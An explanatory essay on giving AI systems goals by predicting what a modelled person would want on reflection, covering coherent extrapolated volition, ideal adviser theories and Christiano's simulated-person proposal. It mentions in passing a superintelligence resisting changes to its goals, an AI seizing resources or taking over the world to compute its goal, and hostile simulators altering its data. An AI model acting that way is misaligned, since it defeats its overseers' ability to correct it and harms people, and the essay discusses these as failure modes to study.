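# Asking the People in an AI's World Model What They Value

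## What it means to ask a person inside an AI's model

An AI that makes plans needs a world model, which represents how things stand and predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action. It also needs a way to rank the possible outcomes, often a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better. A good enough world model would include people, because a system that acts among people has to predict what they do. In principle, it could also predict how they would answer a question. A small family of proposals for giving AI systems good goals relies on this ability. The system finds a person in its world model, works out what she would want after thinking it over, and takes that answer as its goal. Most of these proposals have not been implemented.

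They are attempts at what researchers call value loading, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. Making the AI more capable does not solve this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, argued in his contribution to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) that an accurate model of reality and excellent planning do not determine which goals an AI pursues. An AI does what it was programmed to do, which may differ from what its programmers wanted.

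The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, took happiness as his example. Suppose a programmer wants a utility function that scores each possible world by the amount of happiness in it. No programming language has "happiness" among its built-in terms. Defining it as a kind of enjoyment only swaps one human word for another, and the definition has to end somewhere in mathematical operators and addresses in a computer's memory. Nor can anyone get round this with a table: *Superintelligence* rules out listing every possible world with a value beside it. (Some people doubt that one number per outcome is the right format at all. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues against giving a very capable AI a utility function, because people hold several objectives that do not reduce to one another.)

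Timing makes the problem harder. *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, quotes his dilemma that an unintelligent system may be unable to represent any humanly meaningful value, while a superintelligent one may resist having its goals changed. One solution is to start the machine with interim goals and replace them with the intended ones once it has the concepts to understand them. Asking a modelled person also lets the AI work out the intended values later, but without replacing its goals. The makers fix the question early, and the AI's estimate of the answer improves as its model does.

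### Lists of values and present opinions

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the standard argument against the obvious alternative, which is to write the values down. It treats what a human cares about as a sum of components, U₁(x), U₂(x), U₃(x) and so on, one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Programmers who write ten commandments transfer, at best, ten rough copies, V₁ to V₁₀. Any difference between V₁ and U₁ will cause trouble, but the greater trouble is that the AI would entirely disregard everything from U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. It might then keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky conceded that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, but the point holds without that simplification. He also thought that moral rules work on people because they already share the emotions needed to interpret the rules sensibly.

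Philosophers' own lists partly support him. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an AI alignment wiki, cites the ethicist William Frankena, whose catalogue of things good in themselves begins with life, consciousness and activity, has dozens of items and is surely still incomplete. Even so, *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) still names a broad set of values, with rules for ranking them, as one of two routes to a well-behaved autonomous system. The other, which the paper considers unrealistic, is a machine capable of moral reasoning.

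Copying what people currently think would avoid having to compose a list, but it would preserve their errors. The example on Arbital is the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad worry that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences today could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

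In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, disputed Bostrom's claim that ethical behaviour is especially hard to implement. He argued, in a passage *Superintelligence 20* quotes at length, that an AI able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what they consider moral, and that it is then hard to see the technical obstacle to making it comply. He suggested that the makers name a collection of admirable people, now dead, and forbid the AI to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The AI would know these people from their biographies and could not manipulate them because they were dead. Davis offered this as a minimum standard. He wrote that he would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that considered for itself what is moral.

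Half of this has held up, since language models now use the word "happiness" competently without anyone having defined it in terms of memory addresses. But a system can represent a moral view accurately and have some other goal, so we still need an argument that a system that understands the view will comply with it. Davis's rule also relies on consulting modelled people, because the AI has to predict what the dead would disapprove of. One commenter on the reading group's page pointed out that if the instruction identifies the dead as "the people described in these books", the AI could rewrite the books. Another replied that the makers would have to tie the goal to the people themselves and not to any record of them, and saw no particular reason to think that impossible.

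### Indirect normativity and coherent extrapolated volition

Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity. The makers specify a procedure, such as a person's reflection, that would find the right goal, rather than stating the goal itself. His reason, in *Superintelligence*, is that people may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, describes this as outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI. Mistakes in the makers' ethics then do less damage because the procedure can correct them, but mistakes in the procedure do more.

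Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. In his first example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this Fred's volition. Similarly, if Fred means to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified once he calmed down, the murder is not part of his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wish they were, then acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, the AI prevents people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object to that, but leaves pizza toppings alone.

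Yudkowsky named three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability about which of several things the person might end up wanting. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with someone who would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is today. All three should weaken "do this" faster than "don't do that", and if the extrapolation as a whole is too chaotic, the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. He meant the scheme only as a starting point, to be used first to find out what procedure people would prefer in its place. When he published it, he already doubted whether some of its rules belonged in the starting design, and he warned that he might scrap the idea within a year.

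He did not scrap it, but its advocates do not recommend it for a first attempt. According to Arbital, even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are complicated and value-laden. Philosophers have also objected to idealizing people at all.

### Finding the person, putting the question, using the answer

Bostrom (2014) looked for an easier fallback in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*. He considered an AI that takes guidance from superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, in the hope that some of them have values close to ours. In one version, the AI identifies alien superintelligences in its world model and considers how they would reply if a message describing its predicament appeared in front of them. The AI never sends the message. Bostrom said this would require an "agent detector" that picks the aliens out of the model, an interface for querying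 them, and a way to specify counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different.

The structure is the same with a human in place of the aliens. The AI has to find the person in its model, ask her the question there, and use the answer. A proposal that does only two of these can still fail.

Suppose an AI must decide whether to dam a river. The dam would end the spring floods and supply cheap power, but it would also submerge the lower valley. The AI's makers have told it to do what Maria, a resident, would say to do after thinking about it for a month.

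To ask Maria, the AI has to find the part of its model that corresponds to her, rather than to her sister or a character a local novelist based on her. If it finds the wrong part, it will still get an answer, and the answer may not reveal the mistake.

Asking Maria the question means predicting a month that never happens. Somebody has to decide which engineers' reports she reads that month, whether she talks to the families in the lower valley, and whether she knows that her answer will settle the matter. The wording also matters, since she might say yes to "Should we build the dam?" and no to "Would you like to live beside the reservoir in thirty years?" The researcher Paul Christiano had defined the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after idealized reflection. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, he proposed that one might ask about actions instead. Worlds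 are vast, and judging them might require a person to become someone very different. An action is more familiar, though the person reflecting has to understand its consequences. Christiano did not think this was a great burden, because the reflection need only be as wise as the AI it guides.

The answer can be hard to use. If the predicted Maria says, "Build it, but only if the lower valley agrees," the AI must turn that sentence into something it can act on. It must also decide what to do if its model gives a 60 per cent chance that she would say yes and a 40 per cent chance that she would say no.

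Asking more than one person adds a further difficulty, because the way the AI combines their answers can ruin the result even if every prediction is right. Thomas Cederborg found an example, which Yudkowsky accepts in a note on Arbital. In it, the modelled people bargain over what the AI should do, and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose one person in a hundred sincerely wants to create hell for everyone else, the other ninety-nine would each create heaven for all, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. Failed talks are then worth 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 to an ordinary participant, which is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the one per cent can demand everything.

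### Three neighbouring ideas

Asking a modelled person is easy to confuse with asking a living one. If the AI telephoned the real Maria, she could correct a misunderstanding. But her time and knowledge are limited, and a system that chooses the questions can steer her. Arbital's *AI alignment* lists choosing what to ask and avoiding manipulation among the standard difficulties of consulting a user. Moving the conversation into the model removes the limits on Maria's time, but the AI can still steer her, since a predicted Maria may be as sensitive to phrasing as the real one. She also cannot object that the AI has misrepresented her.

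An AI might instead infer Maria's goals from her behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known method of this kind, a program observes what someone does and searches for goals that would explain it. Say Maria built her house on the flood plain. She may have loved the view, misjudged the river, or been unable to afford higher ground. Each explanation pairs a goal with a belief or a constraint, and her behaviour alone may not show which is right, so the program needs a theory of how people go wrong. An AI needs no such theory to read a predicted reply. That reply may still contain Maria's mistakes, so the proposals give her time to think.

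The makers could instead leave Maria out and define the AI's goal by a concept. If the model has learned something that corresponds to "flourishing", the AI's goal could be to increase it. *Superintelligence 20* describes this scheme, in which a question-answering system that understood human concepts could identify the action that best advances any goal stated in ordinary language. It adds that this is not necessarily safe. Under this scheme, the AI would rate the dammed valley by its flourishing score, and Maria's considered opinion would affect the decision only if the concept happened to give it weight.

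### Why Maria is hard to find

A real AI might model Maria's valley as particles and fields, or as the activations of a neural network, which are long lists of numbers with no agreed individual meaning. Unlike an AI's model in a story, it may have no file marked "Maria". Its makers may know that the model predicts Maria's behaviour very well and still have no idea which part of it represents her.

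In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) pointed out that designers may define an agent's goal in terms of the things its model contains. If the agent then replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an instruction to consult the object called "Maria" has no meaning in a new model that represents only atoms, until somebody supplies a rule for translating it.

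*The AI is the model*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, goes further. An AI's native ontology is the set of terms in which it predicts best. When the essay's narrator, Charlie, wants to go to the gym, "Charlie", "go" and "gym" all belong to a more abstract description than one in terms of atoms, and he has wants only under a description of that sort. No single level of abstraction is correct, so the essay argues that there is no one true utility function to assign to the atoms that make up a person. On this view, the AI cannot find Maria first and add the valley later, because what she wants for the valley only makes sense in a description that also includes orchards and neighbours.

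That is a serious obstacle to any plan for reading Maria's wants directly out of the model. It is less serious for a plan that needs only her words. Whatever terms the AI uses internally, it can predict what text would appear in a certain place, such as a reply from Maria's email account, so nobody has to locate her desires inside the model. Several of the proposals work this way. The makers must then describe precisely where the text would appear, often for a world model that does not exist yet, a difficulty Bostrom noted about his agent detector. The predicted reply might also come from Maria's sister, or from a program that writes in Maria's name, because the account sends whatever is typed into it.

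## What "would want on reflection" means

Even if an AI finds the right Maria in its model and predicts her reply word for word, its makers may not have specified which reply they want. "What Maria would want after thinking about it" could mean what she would want with better information, in a calmer mood, or after a thousand years of argument with copies of herself. These Marias may disagree about the dam. Moral philosophers have worked on the same phrase for a different reason. Many want to explain what is good for a person in terms of what she wants, but people often want things by mistake, as Fred wanted the wrong box.

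Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, trace the idea of what a person would want on reflection to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's good is what he would desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he might do. John Rawls later added the condition that the person has carefully reflected on what it would be like to carry out each plan of life, and John Harsanyi added that the person is in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Connie Rosati named these ideal adviser theories, because each identifies a person's good with what an improved version of that person would advise.

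### Advice from a better-informed self

Most of the later debate is about the version Peter Railton gave in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines a person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows all the facts about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, along with the laws that govern them. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ himself wants, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition. On this account, whatever would satisfy that want is good for A.

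His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

The roundabout wording matters because the two selves have different needs. Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts. It would be good for her to look up the times, but her fully informed self has no wish to, because she already knows them. If we asked the informed self only what she wants for herself, we would wrongly conclude that looking up the times is worthless. We need to ask what she would want her ignorant self to do, which is to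 check. Railton noted that this holds for knowledge in general. A+ wants no more information, since he has it all, but he could still want A to seek some.

An AI could easily misjudge what someone would want on reflection. Suppose it predicts a fully informed Maria and asks her whether she wants to read the engineers' report on the dam. She says no, because she already knows what is in it. If the AI took this as the real Maria's view, it might keep the report from her, even though she has never seen it.

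Railton admitted that his wording does not fully remove the difficulty. A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own present desires when he imagines being A. Giving someone all that knowledge may also change the preferences we hoped to discover. Railton compared this to an instrument that disturbs what it measures, and said we need a theory of the disturbance before we can trust the readings.

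He didn't need to worry about it because, on his account, things aren't good because the adviser wants them. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks, and Lonnie-Plus's want follows from those facts. An AI that had the facts could in principle work out what is good for Lonnie without consulting Lonnie-Plus. But Lonnie is an easy case, since he already wants to feel better and is only wrong about how.

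Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the account does worse with things people want for their own sake. Zhuang's example is David, who is also miserable abroad and is about to turn on a radio that has only dull news, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. If we say David-Plus would want him to go because David already loves music, David's good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton's realism was supposed to avoid. If we say it is because David would love music once he was informed, it is unclear why this should matter to the David who feels nothing for it now. And if only David-Plus can tell whether he would want David to go, Zhuang thinks the account is circular and rests on an unexplained personal desire. The first objection is a bigger problem for Railton than for an AI's makers, who may be happy for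 Maria's good to depend on her psychology. The second is harder for them to dismiss, because they would be acting on desires that people do not yet have.

### Whether one mind can judge every life

To say which life would be best for Maria, her adviser has to know what each life would be like. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that perhaps no single mind could know this. He thought that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to live another without bias. One of his examples, which he recalled in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), was the first kiss. An adviser who tried to learn what each possible first kiss would be like by having them one after another would fail at the second, because she would already have kissed someone.

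We might let Maria forget each life before she starts the next, and give her back all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a quiet life in the valley, with the outlook of someone who has lived ten thousand others, may be nothing like living it, and that the procedure might also drive her mad. We could insist on an adviser who stays sane, but Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that any version of Maria robust enough to do so may be too unlike her to set the standard for her good.

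Rosati went further and argued that the idea of such an adviser is incoherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains the point by comparing two kinds of choice. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach does not change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate either life fully, one must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no settled character from which to prefer one.

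Norlin was not convinced that Rosati had shown this to be impossible rather than very puzzling. He also noticed that her arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options. If "full information" meant everything the person herself is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the result. She herself describes a person in "ordinary optimal conditions", meaning free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

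I think... 

is how an adviser of this humbler sort would have to begin her answers, since she could still be wrong. Whether that matters depends on her job. Muehlhauser and Williamson draw the distinction well. An ideal adviser theory defines what is good for a person, so it has to give the right verdict in every case. Someone who extrapolates a person's wishes to guide an AI, as in coherent extrapolated volition, needs only a method of finding out that is accurate enough for the purpose.

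They suggest that the AI simulate many versions of Maria, starting from different dates in her life and developing along different paths, and appoint some of them to a parliament, where they vote and trade. No single version has to live every life, so none of them needs amnesia. The parliament also deals with another of Sobel's objections, that a person's outlook keeps changing, so she has a different adviser for each moment and the advisers may conflict.

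The parliament's proposers list several problems with it. No member has the experience to compare her life with all the others, so each may misjudge her own. If most of the possible paths drive people insane, most members picked at random will be insane when they vote. Simulating the members accurately enough might create beings that someone has obligations to. The bargaining rules will also affect the outcome, as they would in a parliament of different people.

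### Whether the adviser still speaks for her

Sobel's remaining objection is that the adviser may conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Having known far richer lives, she might see Maria's as we would see our own after severe brain damage. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that a parliament does not obviously help here, since all its members might share the prejudice. One reader of their article suggested that the judgment comes from people's known tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. If so, the AI could correct for it by having the adviser judge how the life goes and ignore how far it falls short of her own. Railton's wording, which puts A+ in A's condition, is meant to do something similar, but it works only if A+ can set her own standards aside.

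Rosati also argues that the adviser's wishes may lack authority, because what is good for a person has to connect with what she cares about, and the adviser may care about different things. A person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it. In Norlin's account of Rosati's example, a tactless woman's adviser needs empathy to understand the discomfort the woman causes her friends. If the woman has no empathy herself, she may not care what her adviser wants.

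In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) defended the adviser against Rosati's related charge that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to become. A woman may hold ideals that conflict with how she is now moved to act. Beaulieu replied that those ideals are among her motivations, and the adviser can take them into account. This reply works for a tactless woman who wishes she were kinder, but it doesn't help with one who is content as she is. Norlin thought it an empirical question whether such people would care what their advisers wanted.

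This problem gets worse as the adviser knows more. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose best guess about value had been some view of this kind, takes "full information" literally and imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, since no human brain could hold it all. This being's ideal world contains patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, computing something it cannot explain to the original Joe. The being says that this something is a bit like happiness, but that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. The alternative is a field of happy puppies, and the being warns that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, the original Joe would agree if he went through the same process. Carlsmith doubts that this settles whether the being has seen something precious or has just become an alien.

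He has more trust in advice from a ghost of himself that has unlimited patience and can go anywhere in space and time, but is no cleverer than he is. The ghost will miss things that the galaxy-sized mind would catch, but Joe can understand the ghost's reasons.

### Why correct a desire at all

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asked the more basic question of why subjectivists about value improve a person's desires before consulting them. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check her watch's battery, because there is a correct time and a weak battery makes the watch less likely to show it. But if the watch's reading determined what time it was, whatever it showed would be right, and she would have no reason to check the battery. Subjectivists think desires work this way, because they hold that a thing is good for someone because she wants it. If they improve her desires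 to get more plausible answers, Enoch argued, they are relying on a standard of what is good that does not come from desire.

Sobel attacked the idea of an ideal adviser in 1994 but defended it against this charge in 2009. He compared the adviser's information to the precautions in a careful taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester would have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These precautions help her respond to what each flavour is actually like, and the tester needs no view about which should win. Similarly, Sobel argued, a desire based on a false picture is for the option as the person imagines it. The adviser's information corrects that picture without prescribing what to want. He added that anyone trying to rig the results would be unlikely to choose an adviser whose opinions are so hard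 to discover.

This reply is good but limited, and Enoch rejected it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. It also relies on what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option, and Sobel says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot supply one. Sobel's earlier paper gave reasons to think that nobody can. Enoch had allowed that his argument does not defeat theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. The makers of an AI could take that position, since they are choosing a procedure and need not claim that it captures what people have always meant by "good". They would still face the practical side of Enoch's point. We can check a watch against another clock, but if there is no independent fact about what is good for Maria, the makers have nothing to check their procedure against.

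Understanding the options better also leaves many conflicts unresolved. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail, and wishes she did not have it. Learning more about the co-worker may not remove the desire. Most idealizers would give priority to the wish because it is a higher-order preference, a preference about her own preferences. Carlsmith asks why that should give it priority, when both are things Harriet wants.

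### Who chooses the idealization

Carlsmith assumes that people have no separate record of their goals in their heads, only a mix of beliefs, habits and feelings. If they had such a record, we could simply add knowledge and intelligence while keeping it fixed. On the view he is examining, a person's values are whatever the idealization produces from that mix, so we can't judge an idealization by checking whether it preserved the person's values.

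His example of the novel shows how awkward this is. The novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Does her idealized self read it? She will say afterwards that it opened her eyes if she does, and will go on thinking of it as brainwashing if she doesn't.

The facts alone don't determine the right procedure. An idealizer who asks for vivid imagination, calm, or freedom from bias is making a value judgment, because the facts alone don't make a cool hour better than a heated one. She could instead use whatever procedure Maria now favours, but Maria may be as torn about procedures as she is about the dam, and if her present preference is final, it can never turn out to have been a mistake. Some people would also choose a procedure that locks in their current beliefs and never lets them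 learn anything.

Correcting this by using the procedure that Maria would favour if she were idealized would be circular, like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule. It is also not enough that Maria would approve of a procedure after going through it, because someone who brainwashed her into wanting only paperclips could easily make her regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

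Adding supervision does not clearly end the regress. Suppose what is good for Carlsmith is whatever ten copies of him would conclude in a thousand years, and another ten copies must approve each step after a thousand years of their own. He asks why there are not a hundred copies, and who checks the checkers. In reply to the essay, one reader suggested going in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, beginning with changes that almost anyone would accept, such as removing an urgent danger. Carlsmith agreed that this version was reasonable. It gives Maria a sensible place to start, but the reader admitted that even the simple steps involve value judgments, and that hard questions about which idealization is best return after a few steps.

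### The same two arguments in a different order

Even a fixed procedure may have no single result, because reflection can be path-dependent, meaning that its end point varies with the order in which arguments and experiences come. Suppose Maria will hear two sound arguments about the dam. One is that the spring floods kill people in most decades and the dam would prevent these deaths, which is a strong reason to build it. The other is that the dam would force forty families in the lower valley from homes they refuse to leave, which is a strong reason not to build it. These arguments do not contradict each other, because neither is meant to settle the matter.

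If Maria hears about the floods first, she may come to see the decision as adding up harms. When she then hears about the families, she counts their loss as a serious harm, but less serious than the deaths, so she says to build. If she hears about the families first, she may conclude that nobody should take a home from people who refuse to give it up. She then sees the floods as a reason for better warnings and higher houses, and says not to build. In both cases she has the same facts, accepts both arguments and makes no error of logic, but the argument she hears first changes how she weighs the second.

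A toy calculation shows why more time may not help. Suppose Maria starts with all her concern uncommitted, and each time she hears an argument, she commits 60 per cent of whatever is still uncommitted to it. The first argument gets 0.6, and the second gets 60 per cent of the remaining 0.4, or 0.24. If she keeps going over the two in turn, the first ends up with 0.6/(1 − 0.16), or about 0.71, and the second with about 0.29, so the gap grows from 0.36 to about 0.43. Suppose instead that each hearing shifts 60 per cent of her total concern to the argument she has just heard, including concern already committed to the other. After many rounds, whichever argument she heard last holds about 0.71, so her answer flips with each hearing and depends on when the AI stops. If she gave both arguments a fresh and equal hearing at the end, order would have no effect. Experiments would be needed to find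 out how real people behave.

Choices can produce the same instability without any argument. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. Her later self can't give her a stable standard, because each possible later self would favor the option she didn't choose.

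These cases may be rare, and most ways of reflecting may lead to roughly the same conclusions. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and adds that partial agreement would still be useful. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote the universe to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake even if those versions disagree about much else. For the dam, the AI could run Maria's month in many orders and treat a conclusion as settled only if nearly all of them support it. Another reader of his essay objected to the common argument that one may as well bet on convergence because nothing is lost if it fails. Someone with firm convictions has something to lose, because a poorly understood procedure might lead her to abandon them.

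Carlsmith's last complaint is about what he calls passivity. Suppose that Maria should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has full information. Under this rule, she should do whatever someone in her position would do. She is already in that position, so the rule doesn't help her. At some point she has to make a choice that does not copy anyone else's. Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are advisers whom a person may accept or reject. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith thought the friend was free to disown that self. If an AI has taken the adviser's answer as its goal, the actual Maria cannot reject that answer unless the AI's makers provide for her refusal.

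### What the question has to fix

Before an AI could predict what Maria would want on reflection, someone would have to answer at least these questions:

1. Whose want counts? It could be what the informed Maria wants for herself or what she would want for the actual Maria, and the film times show that these differ. The makers also have to say which Maria they start from, since the one who has just lived through a flood may disagree with the one from the year before.

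2. Which idealization? Correcting her beliefs about the dam is the easiest part to justify. Making her calmer or more empathetic, or removing desires that she disowns, favours some of her values over others.

3. How long does she think, and with what help? A month leaves her recognizable and probably ignorant of something important. A thousand years with ten copies would catch more of her mistakes, and might produce someone whose reasons she could not follow.

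4. Who may influence her? This includes the engineers, the families, the authors of persuasive novels and the AI itself. Whoever arranges her reading also sets the order, which in the example was enough to decide whether the valley floods.

5. When does she stop? The makers could set a date, wait until her answer holds steady, or let her say when she has finished. If they wait for a steady answer, they also need to say what the AI should do with the dam if it never comes.

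## Christiano's simulated person with unlimited time to think

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) proposed a definition that would leave most of these questions to Maria herself. She would decide how long to think, what to read and whom to consult. The makers would only have to specify her and the place where she does her thinking. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he knew of no earlier precise goal that met even the low standard of not obviously leading to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. When he announced the essay on LessWrong, he told readers that they would not want to run an AI with these values, but that an exact definition would let them state their objections concretely.

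### From a recording to a number

Applied to Maria, the definition has five steps:

1. The makers record her in great detail, for instance by scanning her brain.
2. They define "Maria" as the simplest program that would reproduce the record.
3. They describe an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and speed, and connect the program to it, so that Maria can type commands and read the results.
4. Maria thinks for as long as she likes. She can copy herself and run any program she can write.
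5. She types a number. That number is the AI's utility, and the AI tries to make it as high as possible.

In the second step, the makers find Maria. *Superintelligence 21*, the reading group's notes on Bostrom's account of the proposal, describes this as a search for the simplest system that would match high-resolution data about a real human. The imaginary computer is easier to specify. Christiano said a formal description of the programming language Python, running with unlimited memory, would be enough.

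The AI is told to raise the number Maria types. Its behaviour affects that number, even though a fixed computation has a fixed result, because Maria can use her computer to simulate our world, with the AI in it, and see what happened to the valley. Suppose she would type 0.3 if the AI built the dam over the families' objections and 0.8 if it found another way to stop the floods. Before deciding, the AI can reason that if it builds the dam, the AI in Maria's simulation builds it too, and she types 0.3. So it looks for another way. This works only if the AI treats the number's dependence on its choice as a reason to act, which not every theory of rational choice does.

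One reader doubted a number could express everything that matters about a choice. Christiano hoped a number would be enough, because Maria could use it to control the AI in detail. For example, she could give a high number only if the AI replaced itself with a different sort of agent that she had designed.

### Reasoning about a computation nobody runs

Nobody carries out the last two steps. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares Maria's number to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and far too large to find by counting. Mathematicians still know a good deal about that number. By the prime number theorem, roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ whole numbers below 2^(2^100) is prime.

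The AI is supposed to treat Maria's number in the same way. It needs reasonable beliefs about what would raise or lower the number, which it can form without simulating her. In Christiano's example, the makers can be confident that Maria would give a low number to a world in which the AI tortures people. If the AI can carry out any reasoning the makers can, it will reach the same conclusion and avoid torture from the start.

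Some readers thought the AI might do more than reason. Being unsure of its goal gives it a motive to find out more, so it might turn everything within reach into computers to calculate Maria's number. A defender of the proposal answered that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. He was more worried that it would fail to do anything at all on realistic hardware.

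The same worry led to a case in which the makers can work out what the definition favours but the AI cannot. A cryptographic hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a file but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the file. Suppose the makers give the AI a hash of Maria's brain record instead of the record itself, with the hash long enough to pick out a single record. They also add a first step to the definition, which is to search all possible records for the one that produces this hash. The search is easy with unlimited speed, so the definition still leads to the same Maria and the same number. But it is infeasible on a real computer, because even a 1,000-bit record has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, candidates.

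The makers know whose brain they scanned, so they are as sure as before that torture would get a low number. The AI has only a meaningless code, and it cannot tell from the definition whether the person behind the code is kind or cruel. So the makers cannot assume that the AI can do all the reasoning they can. The objector thought that the original record might be little more useful to the AI, because an AI that starts with modest computing power may be unable to turn a brain scan into a usable model of a person.

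Christiano replied that the AI would not have to start from the scan. People predict one another well, and an AI that noticed this could borrow their models or ask them. The objector wanted to know what the AI could ask, since nobody can define "torture" formally. This is less of a problem now that language models use such words competently. But in the hash case, the AI also has to trust the makers' claim that the code came from Maria, so it can be no surer of its goal than of their honesty. Christiano later called the difficulty of reasoning about such an abstract definition a basic concern, and his 2021 reformulation requires only that the AI predict things about people in futures it might bring about.

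### The shortest program that fits the record

The definition also has to pick out Maria and not something else that fits her record. A simplicity prior gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If a rival program reproduces the record as well as the intended one but is 10 bits shorter, it gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. If these are the only two candidates, the rival has 99.9 per cent of the total weight and Maria has 0.1 per cent. If the definition instead takes the shortest program, it picks the rival even when the rival is only one bit shorter.

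More data can rule out some rival programs. In a later exchange, Christiano discussed the worry that minds are fragile, so that a small error in specifying one would ruin it. He thought this fragility made a person easier to specify, because a slightly broken copy soon makes predictions that the record contradicts. But if two programs both reproduce the whole record, the ratio between them stays at 1,024 to 1 however long the record becomes.

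There may be many such programs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists four ways to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate her and her surroundings, the whole Earth, the whole universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. The Solomonoff prior, the standard mathematical version of a simplicity prior, ignores how long a program takes to run. Simulating the universe may therefore count as simpler than simulating the Earth, because the universe began in a simpler state.

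Some invented figures show how large the difference might be. A program for Maria's brain alone might need a billion bits, most of them describing particular connections between cells. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe might need ten thousand bits, and directions for finding Maria's keyboard another ten million. The program for the universe, including those directions, is then about 990 million bits shorter.

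Christiano (2011) had already described this problem in *Hazards for formal specifications*. If the universe has a short description, the best specification of a human's behaviour will consist mostly of that description, and the makers will have learned nothing about the human alone. They need a model of Maria that they can separate from the valley and connect to an imaginary computer. A program that simulates the universe and outputs what she types predicts her perfectly well, but it doesn't give them a separate model of her.

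The length of a program also depends on the language in which it is written, so the shortest program in one language may not be the shortest in another. The usual response is that priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate. A second problem is that nobody can compute the exact prior, and the usual response is to approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two responses are in tension. Convergence would not help much with Maria anyway, because the makers want to know what she would do at a computer that does not exist, and they will never have data about that.

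### How a hostile hypothesis could win

A program that simulates our universe at least outputs what Maria really typed. The 2011 post also discusses hostile hypotheses, in which some other agent has arranged the data. For example, beings with far greater resources might be simulating the makers' laboratory, which would let them predict the recording. If they can also alter the laboratory, they can choose what the recording shows, and the makers may never notice.

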